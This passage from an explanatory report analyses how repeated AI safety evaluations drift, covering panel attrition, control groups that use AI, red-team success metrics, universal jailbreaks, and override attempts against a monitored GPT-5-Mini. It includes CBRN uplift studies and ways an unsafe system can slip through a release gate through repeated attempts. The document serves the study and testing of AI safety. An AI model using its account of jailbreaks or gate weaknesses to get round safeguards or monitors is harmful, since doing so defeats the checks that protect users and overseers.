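| Attrition shifts the answers equally in both cycles | 11% | 0 | −9 points |

The same figures support opposite conclusions. The assumption of unrelated departures is hard to believe here, because half of the harmed participants left and nobody else did. Das and colleagues also consider that leaving might depend only on people's first answers. In that case, the developer would count each of the ten remaining harmed participants twice, to stand in for the ten who left. This gives 20 out of 100, the same as the fresh sample, so again there is no difference for panel conditioning to explain. Neither of these two more plausible assumptions is safe if people left because of something that happened after the first cycle.

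Das and colleagues applied the method to a Dutch internet panel. In 2003, 19.3% of respondents said they knew what campylobacter (a cause of food poisoning) was. Two years later, 28.1% of returning respondents and 21.9% of new ones said so. Under each assumption, panel conditioning accounted for about 6 points, or nearly all of the gap. Because almost 19% of the panel had left, its effect without any assumption could have been anywhere from 1 to 24 points, and the lower limit was not significantly different from zero.

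The evidence was stronger for a question on whether people had heard of a Dutch pensions foundation. Attrition was lower, at 10.7%, and even the lower limit, 3.9 points, was significantly above zero. Questions about attitudes, behaviour and expectations showed no significant gap between returning and fresh respondents.

The distance between the limits is at most the share who left divided by the share who stayed. This maximum is 11 percentage points with 10% attrition and 43 with 30%. So even when most of the panel stays, a gate with a narrow margin can be impossible to interpret without assumptions.

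The method also requires the fresh sample to be drawn at random from the same population as the original panel, without selective refusals. METR's new developers met neither condition. In a safety gate, the system also changes between cycles, so people may leave a study of a frustrating first version for different reasons than a study of a smoother second one. The system's developer therefore cannot assume that attrition has the same effect each time.

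### When new recruits already know AI

Even new participants often have experience with AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most participants in such studies will be college students who already know AI systems. Respondents to METR's survey had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months.

This experience changes what an uplift study finds. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another warned that the results of repeating a study with the same group six months later would be hard to interpret, because participants would have become more familiar with language models. New recruits would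 also have had those six months to gain familiarity.

The recruits' level of education also affects the measured gain from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI raised the scores of people with less education by 1.24 standard deviations and those of people with more education by 0.83. If 80% of the recruits in one cycle have less education, these figures give an average gain of 1.16. If only 20% do in the next cycle, the average is 0.91. The system would appear about a fifth less powerful because different people signed up.

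### Control groups that use AI

As AI spreads, study participants who are supposed to work without it are also exposed to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers only benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that websites contain AI-written text, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get AI help without looking for it. Control participants may also use a chatbot at home after a session, or get advice from someone in the AI group.

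One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted user studies of AI with drug trials, in which the control group probably can't obtain the drug. Bonuses for good performance make participants more like determined attackers, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it, so the true uplift ratio is 2. If some members of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the AI group, the measured ratio falls as AI use spreads:

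| Cycle | Control group using AI | Control group's success | Measured uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 1.33 |

A gate that rejects any system with an uplift above 1.5 would reject this system twice and then pass it, even though the system had not changed. This error is particularly dangerous because it makes a harmful system look safer.

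The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group, lending participants laptops that block AI sites, and letting people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they cheated so that researchers can exclude their data. These measures can reduce deliberate AI use, but do not remove what participants have already learnt from AI or the AI-written pages they find in a search. Excluding people who admit to cheating also introduces selection bias if they differ from the rest, for example because they were the most determined to succeed.

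If almost everyone uses AI, however, a control group without it may no longer represent the realistic alternative. A developer may want to know how much a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones, and a control group that uses those models then gives the right comparison. The danger is that the comparison point moves with every release. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of four successive models raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3 over its predecessor, none exceeds a limit of 1.5, but together they raise it by

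$$1.3^4\approx 2.9$$

METR's comparison of a newer model with an older one would have the same weakness if it were used as a safety gate, unless someone also tracked the total.

### What a fresh sample can restore

Fresh participants have not seen the study's questions or learnt its procedure, and they include the kind of people who tend to leave. In the chatbot example, the chatbot would again harm about 20 people in a new group of 100 in the first month, so the developer would see that the panel's 11% was too low.

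Recruiting more participants makes the sample more representative only if the kinds of people who are missing still agree to take part. If METR had recruited another hundred developers on the same terms, its estimate would have been more precise but no more representative, because developers who refused to work without AI would still have been missing.

Recruitment also cannot bring back a population that has never used chatbots, or an internet without AI-written text. The control groups of older studies may be the best remaining evidence of what people can do without AI, if the task and the other tools have not changed much.

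New recruits also can't show what happened to the people who left. The ten harmed participants had used the chatbot for a month before they dropped out, and they may since have recovered or got worse. To find out, the developer has to contact them, perhaps offering to pay for one short interview.

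## Repeated red-team exercises

Recruiting new participants is less clearly a good remedy in red-team exercises than in most user studies, where what participants learn between rounds is a nuisance. Red-teamers need to learn, because their job is to try an attack, watch how the system responds and adjust, as a real attacker would. A team that has spent months on a chatbot therefore usually tests it harder than a new team would.

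Experience can also make the test easier for the system to pass, because red-teamers may tire, get bored, or keep returning to the kind of attack that worked last time. A developer who brings back the same team may not know whether changes in the team have raised or lowered the attack success rate. If the team has become twice as effective and the new version is twice as hard to attack, the success rate stays the same, and the developer may conclude that the new safeguards achieved nothing. An unchanged system would look twice as safe if the team had become half as effective.

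### Three ways to count successes

Success per attempt, often called the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that work. Successes per person-hour is the number of successful attacks divided by the hours people worked. Attempts to first success, or hours to first success, measures how much effort someone needs to break the system once.

Suppose ten red-teamers work ten hours each, make 1,000 attempts in total and succeed 50 times. In the next cycle, the same people work the same hours on a new version. The developer counts only attacks that differ from the old ones, and 25 succeed.

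| What happened | Attempts | Successes | Per attempt | Per person-hour | Old successful attacks that still work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First cycle | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.50 | – |
| The model is safer | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 10 of 50 |
| The model is the same, and the team is tired and slow | 500 | 25 | 5% | 0.25 | 50 of 50 |
| The model is the same, and the team has run out of good ideas | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 50 of 50 |

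Successes per person-hour fall by half in every case. Measuring success per attempt can identify a team that has slowed down, but not one that has run out of ideas or keeps up its pace by making careless attempts. Replaying the old attacks helps, because nearly all of them should still work on an unchanged model. But if the developer has trained the new version on those attacks, it may resist them and still be vulnerable to others.

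The average number of attempts to a first success can mislead if the developer leaves out people who never succeed. Suppose all ten red-teamers break the first version, after 20 attempts on average. Only two break the second, after 10 attempts on average, and the other eight give up after 50 each. The average among those who succeeded has halved, which makes the second version look easier to break. When everyone's attempts are counted, the success rate falls from one in 20 to one in 210 (two successes in 2 × 10 + 8 × 50 = 420 attempts).

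Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Red-team researchers compare the success rate of single attempts with the share of attacks that work at least once in many tries, which is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time has a $1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$ chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. A developer who allowed fewer tries in the second cycle would measure a lower success rate even if the system had not changed.

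### What the early exercises held fixed

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 US crowdworkers. The researchers randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes and four kinds, without telling them which they were attacking. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, and workers could come back for more tasks. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the data came from returning participants. However, the study was one long exercise, not a series of cycles.

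Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three kinds did not. Some workers were much more effective than others, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for each person's average ability. That adjustment can't account for someone who improves or gets bored during the study. Random assignment spreads such changes evenly across models that people attack in the same period. But Anthropic had built two of the four kinds using attacks on an earlier kind, so some of the people who attacked the earlier kind must have had less practice. The study is better evidence of how the models compare than of how red-teamers change.

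It also shows that people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on a five-point scale, their agreement with one another and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If red-teamers judge their own attacks, a change in what they count as success can change the success rate even when the attacks and replies are equally harmful.

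Meta's exercises for Llama 2 were closer to a repeated safety gate. *Llama 2* (2023) describes rounds of red-teaming over several months, involving more than 350 staff, contractors and outside specialists overall. Meta used data from the exercises to train later versions. For one model size, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

The measure and the model's size stayed the same, but Meta does not say how many people returned or whether each round covered the same harms. Changes in the team or its targets could explain part of the fall. Meta also reports that each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. Changes in the red-teamers cannot explain this, because the prompts were fixed, but the model may have learnt to refuse those prompts and few others.

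If red-teamers had only repeated old prompts at the same pace, a 90% rejection rate would have cut their successes from 1.8 to about 0.18 an hour. They still succeeded 0.45 times an hour after several updates, so they had probably found new attacks. The results are good evidence that Meta fixed many known faults, but not that the model had become four times as safe.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta continued recurring red-team exercises for Llama 3 and used the findings to improve its benchmarks and training data. Not knowing which participants returned matters less for this purpose, because a new fault is useful whoever finds it.

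Research outside safety has separated changes in people from changes in models more clearly. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which online workers read a paragraph and wrote sentences about it, trying to make a language model misjudge whether each sentence followed from the paragraph. Workers earned a bonus when they succeeded. One group faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, while another faced the original model throughout. Both groups worked at the same time of day and wrote 550 sentences a round, and nobody could join both.

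Workers' success rate fell against the retrained model but stayed roughly level against the fixed one. Boredom or a lack of ideas should have lowered both rates, so the retraining very probably caused the decline. Individual workers may still have changed, since the effects of learning and boredom may have cancelled out. Different people also took part in different rounds, which Wallace and colleagues give as the reason the rate against the fixed model moved up and down.

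*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports four sessions with a single annotator, in which the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0% to 44%, 50% and then 61%. In sessions with two annotators, who were not always the same people, the share stayed between 57% and 62%. The single-annotator sessions show that a person can improve quickly, but one case is not enough to tell whether this is typical.

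### Three systems in one exercise

In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers avoided comparing different rounds by having one pool of 127 red-teamers attack three systems. The study tested whether a model would keep following its highest-ranking instructions, such as an order to protect a password, when a user tried to override them. The systems were GPT-5-Mini, a version with extra training against such attempts, and that trained version with a monitor checking its answers. The red-teamers could refine their attacks after seeing the system's replies.

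| System | Tasks | Tasks with a success | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 32.8 | 1.5% |
| With extra training | 265 | 11.7% | 52.4 | 0.4% |
| With extra training and a monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43.1 | 0.2% |

Each person received ten tasks, each of a different type and paired with a system, so someone who had learnt to break one type of task could not reuse that method on another system. General skill could still grow over the ten tasks, which would disadvantage whichever system people tended to attack last.

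The payment scheme gave people a reason to keep trying. The researchers added $30 to a bounty for each person attacking a combination, usually 17 people for a total of $510, and those who succeeded split it. At a success rate of 36.2%, about six winners would get $83 each, while at 7.1%, a single winner would get the whole bounty. The scheme also discouraged people from sharing successful attacks, since sharing would have made individuals look more capable than they were.

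The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is far too large to be chance. People also made more attempts against the trained version, so giving up sooner does not explain the fall. The training made the system about three times as hard to break when measured by tasks (36.2/11.7), and nearly four times as hard when measured by attempts (1.5/0.4). A release rule that requires a particular improvement therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

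The evidence that the monitor added protection is weaker. The percentages correspond to 31 successes without it and 19 with it, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.07, assuming tasks were independent). People also made about 18% fewer attempts against the monitored system, so reduced effort may have contributed. Missing or excluded tasks could also have affected the result, because it covers 804 tasks, while 127 people doing ten each would have done 1,270.

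When people rarely break a system, the effort needed for a first success can be more informative than a success rate close to zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 40 times as much effort on the later one to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. If the experts had become better with practice, the safeguards improved even more than these figures suggest.

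But the time to a single discovery depends heavily on luck. Suppose discoveries come at random at a constant rate. If two models are equally secure, the chance that one takes at least $r$ times as long to break as the other is

$$\frac{2}{1+r}$$

Luck alone would produce at least a 40-fold difference between two discovery times in about 5% of comparisons, and at least a tenfold difference in about 18%. A developer who times one discovery per version could easily mistake luck for a large improvement. For now, a gate also cannot require that experts find nothing, because AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

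### How instructions change the result

Red-teamers' findings also depend on what the organisers ask them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-team exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. The researchers then turned five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, into 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to attack five models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

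The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Instructions that named a broad area of risk led to more successes (18.3%) than those that named a narrower one (16.1%) or one specific harm (17.3%), although the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The area of risk typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the choice of model (1.31).

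The results for examples and definitions are only suggestive, because the five original sets of instructions also differed in other ways. No people took part, and human red-teamers may respond differently. Still, a developer who adds a definition of harm between cycles to make an exercise more rigorous could lower the success rate without making the system safer.

Instructions also limit which faults an exercise can reveal. Anthropic had trained its 2022 models partly on code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks involving code. They suggest that mentioning code in the instructions might have produced some. A low success rate is not evidence that a model is safe in areas nobody explored. Returning red-teamers may also keep following old instructions from habit, so new wording may affect them less than it affects a new team.

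### When success narrows the search

People who find a successful attack learn what works, but they may also be tempted to stop looking for other kinds. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used a fill-in template to produce many similar attacks with little thought. Most were paid per set of conversations, so working faster raised their hourly earnings.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, observed learning and repetition within 45 minutes. They asked 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities to get chatbots to produce prejudiced responses about such graduates. Most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. After that, they tended to keep the successful pattern and change the details. One participant used the same broad strategy in five of eight attacks.

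Experiments with AI attackers measure this narrowing more precisely. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success and tracked how much its attacks differed from one another. After 12 updates to the attacker, its attacks retained 50% of their original variety against a fixed model and 89% against a model that was also learning to resist. In a related study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the typical success rate rose from about 4% to 40% during training while variety declined, so a rising success rate does not rule out narrowing.

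Tava ran each condition only once, and people may behave differently from a trained model. But Wallace and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction among human workers. Sentences written against their fixed model had an average similarity score of 41.9, compared with 39.5 for the retrained one. In equal-sized samples, workers used 24,800 distinct word pairs against the fixed model and 25,600 against the retrained one. A changing system may push people towards new ideas, but more varied wording doesn't guarantee that they find more varied faults.

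Narrowing can make a small repair look like a large improvement. Suppose 40 of a team's 50 successful attacks exploit one fault, and each of the other ten exploits a different one. Fixing the common fault stops 80% of these attacks but leaves ten of the eleven known faults. Counting distinct faults reveals that most remain, which all three usual measures can fail to show.

### The strain of provoking harmful replies

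Red-teaming can also hurt the people who do it. On average, participants in the South Korean study rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7. Their distress rose significantly during the task, with a large standardised effect of 1.08. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, while their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

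Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and several felt proud of exposing the chatbots' prejudice even when the replies hurt them. Developers therefore can't assume that participants who want to continue are unharmed. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from thinking about discrimination rather than from the replies. The researchers had also excluded applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might suffer more.

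Anthropic's reviewers, who read and rated attacks written by others, reported much less strain. In 49 survey responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could skip disturbing conversations and had regular contact with the research staff, and most of the material probably did not target them personally. The survey was voluntary, so people who felt worse may have been less likely to answer.

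Neither study followed people through several cycles of testing. If the most distressed red-teamers drop out, a developer may lose the people who are best at recognising certain harms.

### Veterans and newcomers

Veterans know which defences earlier versions had and can spend their time on harder attacks. Anthropic's staff, who knew the models well, found a type of successful attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' dataset. This fits the idea that veterans find deeper faults, but the staff had more technical knowledge than most crowdworkers, so red-teaming experience may not have been the reason.

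Newcomers do not have the team's habits, but they do not necessarily bring different ideas. Ten recruits with the same background and instructions may all begin with the same obvious attacks. The South Korean participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or witnessed, and believed that outsiders could not have asked such probing questions. Kim and colleagues did not test outsiders for comparison, but they cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. A newcomer's life experience may matter more for finding different faults than their absence from earlier cycles.

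None of these exercises compared the faults that returning and new red-teamers found in the same system. A developer could do so by counting how many faults the groups have in common. If veterans find $V$ distinct faults, newcomers find $N$, and $B$ of these appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of the total:

$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{V \times N}{B}$$

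Suppose veterans find 20 faults and newcomers find 15. If five faults appear on both lists, the two groups together have found 30 of an estimated 60. If 12 appear on both lists, they have found 23 of an estimated 25, and the newcomers have added only three.

The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the developer sends the groups to look for different harms, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The developer also has to decide beforehand when two successful attacks count as the same fault, since otherwise a veteran who reuses one trick could be credited with finding many faults.

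## Study designs and release rules that allow for drift

When veterans and newcomers test the same system at the same time, the difference between their results shows the effect of experience. This comparison can help explain the falling flag rate in the earlier example, where one panel flagged 12% of replies from a chatbot's first version, 9% from the second and 6% from the third. Suppose the developer recruits a fresh group for the third cycle, who flag 10% of the third version's replies.

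The panel's members were also new when they flagged 12% in the first cycle. The rate among newcomers therefore fell by 2 points, to 10%, and this fall is due to the system. The 4-point gap between the newcomers' 10% and the panel's 6% is drift. Harmful replies fell by only about a sixth, although the panel's rate halved.

This division is correct only if the groups are comparable. The developer has to recruit both groups in the same way and give them the same instructions, and newcomers must have the same standards in both cycles. If the public became more tolerant between cycles, part of the 2 points is drift too. The 4 points also combine the effect of taking part with the effect of people leaving the panel, and the method of Das and colleagues can only partly separate the two.

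With 1,000 independent judgements per group, the margin of error is about 2.7 points for the 2-point improvement and about 2.4 points for the 4-point drift. The developer would have good evidence that the panel had drifted, but not that the chatbot had improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point fall, the developer would need about 3,800 judgements per group, and more if each person judges many replies.

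### Fresh samples and rotating panels

If the developer recruits new people for every cycle, the only effects left are those of the new version and the passage of time. But the developer has to find, screen and train a full group each time, and differences between the groups add noise.

A rotating panel replaces some of its members in each cycle, as the US survey behind the unemployment rate does every month. Suppose a third of the members are new in each cycle and everyone stays for three. From the third cycle on, people in their first, second and third rounds all judge the same version, so the developer can see the effect of experience. Compared with recruiting a full fresh sample each cycle, this cuts recruitment costs by two thirds, but the margin of error on the newcomers' result is about 1.7 times as wide.

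Neither design separates the version from the date, because everyone meets each new version at the same time.

### Bringing back an old version

To separate changes in participants from changes in the system, the developer can reuse anchor items, such as stored replies, or a frozen reference version, which is an old system that participants can still talk with.

Write $V$, $E$ and $D$ for the total effects of version, experience and date between the first and third cycles. Suppose the panel judges the first version's replies again in the third cycle and flags 8% of them, instead of the original 12%. In percentage points, the developer now has three equations:

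$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Panel, new version:}\quad & V+E+D=-6\\
\text{Newcomers, new version:}\quad & V+D=-2\\
\text{Panel, old version again:}\quad & E+D=-4
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $V=-2$, $E=-4$ and $D=0$, so the whole 2-point fall among newcomers is due to the system. If the panel had flagged 7% of the old replies, the date would account for one of those points and the system for the other.

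These equations assume that experience lowers every flag rate by the same number of points. Experienced members might instead overlook 40% of what newcomers would flag, which would also lower a 10% flag rate to 6%. They would then flag 7.2% of the old replies, and the equations would give an improvement of 1.2 points instead of 2.

A more reliable method is to recruit new participants for the third cycle and randomly give each one the first or the third version. Experience and date are then the same for both groups, so the difference between their results gives $V$ directly. The developer has to keep the old version running, with its original instructions and tools, and needs participants for both versions. If the old version is known to be harmful, using it may be unethical, and stored replies are the safer choice.

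Anchor items, which are repeated from one round to the next, are cheaper, but participants may recognise them, and a set chosen for the system's first version may contain none of the faults that appear in its third. Replacing a quarter of the items each round reduces both problems, and consecutive rounds still share most of their items.

### Four groups instead of two

Experience may also change how clearly people see an improvement. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a four-group design to find out whether taking a test before a treatment changes the treatment's apparent effect. To use it for a safety gate, a developer recruits everyone at once, randomly chooses half of them for the first cycle and asks the other half to wait. In the second cycle, chance decides within each half who gets the old version and who gets the new one. The results might be:

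| In the first cycle | Version in the second cycle | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| Took part | Old | 9% |
| Took part | New | 8% |
| Waited | Old | 12% |
| Waited | New | 10% |

The new version lowers the rate by 2 points among people who waited but by only 1 point among those who took part in the first cycle. Experience has made people more lenient and halved the apparent improvement. Everyone joined at the same time, so the recruitment date cannot explain the difference, as it might in a rotating panel. Attrition still can, because some people may have disliked the first cycle and left.

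The developer has to pay half of the recruits to wait and needs a large sample. With four equal groups, detecting a difference between the two version effects takes four times as many people as detecting an average version effect of the same size. The design is therefore better for occasionally checking a panel than for testing every release.

### Crossover trials and the second attempt

In a crossover trial, each participant uses both versions in random order, usually with a break in between. Lasting differences between people cancel out, so the trial needs fewer participants. If a person's two results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number needed, as a share of the number for a trial with separate groups, is

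$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

If each person's results under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs a fifth as many people as a trial with separate groups. Crossover designs are common. Wang and Baiocchi found them in 65 of the 189 reviewed trials that randomised people rather than single decisions.

The break between periods should remove the effects of the first, but it removes some better than others. A night's sleep should cure tiredness, but in the security-warning experiment it restored only about half of the attention lost during the day. People also remember how to write good prompts and the questions on the questionnaire. Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of practice only if people learn equally much from both versions. Otherwise, the comparison remains biased however long the break is.

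A recent uplift study shows the risk of giving everyone the two conditions in the same order. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

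| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with internet access only | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans with internet access only | Does not return |
| C | Plans with the model | Does not return |

The researchers measured the model's help with revision by comparing group A's plans from the two days. But on the second day, these participants also had four more hours, a night's rest and a second attempt, any of which could have improved their plans.

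The other groups cannot correct for this. Group B never made a second attempt, so nobody knows how much its plans would have improved without the model. Group C provides a sound measure of what the model adds to a first attempt, but not of what it adds to a revision. The study lacks a group that returns on the second day with internet access only. Suppose that group's scores rose from 30 to 37 out of 100 while group A's rose from 30 to 42. The model would then have added 5 points to the revision, not 12. The framework counts a gain as material only if it covers at least 10% of the scale, so with the extra group, the revision gain would no longer count as material.

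Gupta and colleagues limit the error from repeated attempts by requiring a statistically significant gain of at least that size on the same measure in both comparisons. A second attempt cannot explain a gain in group C. But the requirement can hide real uplift if participants are bored on the second day or if the model helps only those who start from scratch. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

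Only the radiological domain met the study's criteria for material uplift. The company then trained the model not to give the kinds of help the study had identified and updated its content filter. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether anyone from the first study took part in the follow-up. Returning participants could have made the test harder for the model to pass because they had practised, or easier because they had lost interest.

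### Google's experiments on user learning

With staggered entry, people start using a system at different times, so on any given day some have long experience of it and others have none. Google used an extreme form of this design to test whether people who see more adverts learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not work, because the immediate effect of showing more adverts changed with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Even small changes in that effect could hide the slow effect of learning.

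Their first solution was to treat both groups identically at the end of the test. If people who have seen extra adverts for three months now see the same adverts as everyone else and still click less, their earlier experience must be the reason. But the researchers learn nothing until the end.

Their second solution gave daily results. Each day, the researchers randomly chose new browsers from a large pool that showed the usual adverts, and gave them the changed adverts for that day only. They compared these browsers with others that had shown the changed adverts for months. Both groups showed the same adverts that day, so any difference came from what users had seen before. This is essentially a daily measurement of Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect.

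*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) describes ten experiments in which people's readiness to click on adverts changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The paper reports that this readiness depended on the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

A company with millions of chatbot users could do something similar. It would leave most users on the old version, give a small group the new version for months, and let a different random sample try it each day. If the long-term group began checking fewer answers than the one-day users, the company would see reliance growing as it happened. The company would need to measure a behaviour that its logs record reliably and keep counting people who stopped using the product. A panel of a few hundred people cannot supply new users every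 day, so smaller developers would have to stagger entry by weeks or cycles.

### The stepped double wedge

Staggered entry shows what happens when people gain access to a system, but not what happens when they lose it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a "stepped double wedge". Chance assigns some people to have an algorithm's help throughout and some never to have it. Others start without help and gain it at staggered times, and the rest start with help and lose it at staggered times. At any point after the start, the researchers can estimate all four effects of repeated use:

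| Effect | People whose results count | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Have always had help so far | Have never had help so far |
| Immediate | Are getting help for the first time | Have never had help so far |
| Habituation | Have always had help so far | Are getting help for the first time |
| Skilling | Have just lost help | Have never had help so far |

People who will switch later count towards the "always" or "never" group until they switch. Three of the four comparisons use people who have never had help, so the "never" group should be the largest. For 200 people and three periods, Wang and Baiocchi's formula assigns 45 to never have help and 37 to always have it. Another 32 gain help in the second period and 37 in the third, while 23 lose it in the second and 26 in the third.

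This design estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple trial with 100 people in each of two permanent groups. By the third period, only the 82 people who never switch still contribute to the estimate, so its margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide. A small trial that needs only the global effect should therefore use the simple design.

Another common design randomly gives or withholds help for each single decision. This is efficient, since everyone contributes to both conditions, but the estimate is biased if people adapt. Suppose an algorithm is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. People's answers match its recommendation 50% of the time when they cannot see it, 70% when they first see it, and 90% after long use, whether or not it is right. Long-term users then answer correctly in

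$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$$

of cases, compared with 50% for people without help. The true long-run effect is 24 points. In a trial that gives help on a random half of decisions, people have half as much exposure, so under Wang and Baiocchi's model their answers match the algorithm's only 80% of the time when they have help. They are right in 68% of those cases, and the trial reports an effect of 18 points.

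The bias can also make a system look too good. If people learn to ignore an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, participants who see only half of its recommendations will keep following it for longer than real users would, because they also see only half of its mistakes. The trial then overestimates the benefit.

Removing this bias is not always worth the loss of precision. In simulations where people increasingly agreed with the algorithm, the double wedge estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising single decisions only in larger trials. It needed more than about 175 participants if past use mattered a lot, and about 3,700 if it mattered little. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants. But randomising single decisions gives no straightforward estimate of the other three effects, so a developer who worries about lost skill still needs people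 who start and stop using the algorithm at different times.

A developer who wants to use the double wedge also has to freeze one version for the length of the trial. If participants are colleagues who might share their experiences, randomising whole workplaces is better.

### Ten attempts at one gate

Even a perfectly designed study can fail as a gate if the developer may repeat it until the system passes. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing by luck. In ten independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is

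$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

A reported pass therefore means little without the number of attempts. Suppose half of all candidate systems are unsafe and a safe one passes 90% of the time. If a system passes on its first attempt, the chance that it is unsafe is about 5%. If we know only that it passed at least once in ten attempts, the chance is about 29%. A developer who tests an unchanged system ten times should combine the data from all ten attempts, and nine failures and one pass would then count heavily against release.

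The 40% figure is based on using new people and new test items in each round. If the same people judge the same replies again, they will mostly repeat their verdicts, and the risk stays closer to 5%. But a developer who keeps the same panel can make the mistake of adjusting the system to that panel's tastes. If the members object to a blunt tone, for example, a friendlier version may pass while giving the same dangerous advice.

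This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to game the test. Suppose a team tries twenty variants of a chatbot, and the panel judges 1,000 replies from each. In the long run, the panel would flag 12% of the replies from every variant, but by luck alone the best variant in this test will typically get about 10%. The team picks it and reports an improvement, but a fresh group judging new replies would probably flag about 12%.

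One remedy is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted risk of a false pass among them. With ten attempts at a 0.5% risk each, the total risk is just under 5%. Each study then needs roughly 70% more participants than it would at a 5% risk to keep a safe system's chance of passing at 90%. If the developer cannot say how many attempts it will need, it can allow a 2.5% risk on the first and halve it for each later attempt. The total never exceeds 5%, but each new attempt needs more participants than the last to keep the same chance of passing.

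The limit should cover all attempts to release a product with the same suspected danger, unless an independent reviewer agrees that a repair is substantial. Developers may object that a repaired system is a new system and deserves a new allowance, which is reasonable when the repair addresses a known cause of failure. But if every revision came with a new allowance, a developer could make ten trivial changes and be back at 40%.

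Checking the results repeatedly during a single study creates a similar problem. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data is collected will find an effect in about 14% of studies where none exists. Testing at about the 1.6% level at each of the five checks brings that rate back to 5%. This sequential approach still lets the developer stop early when a danger is obvious.

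### How medical-device testing separates development from validation

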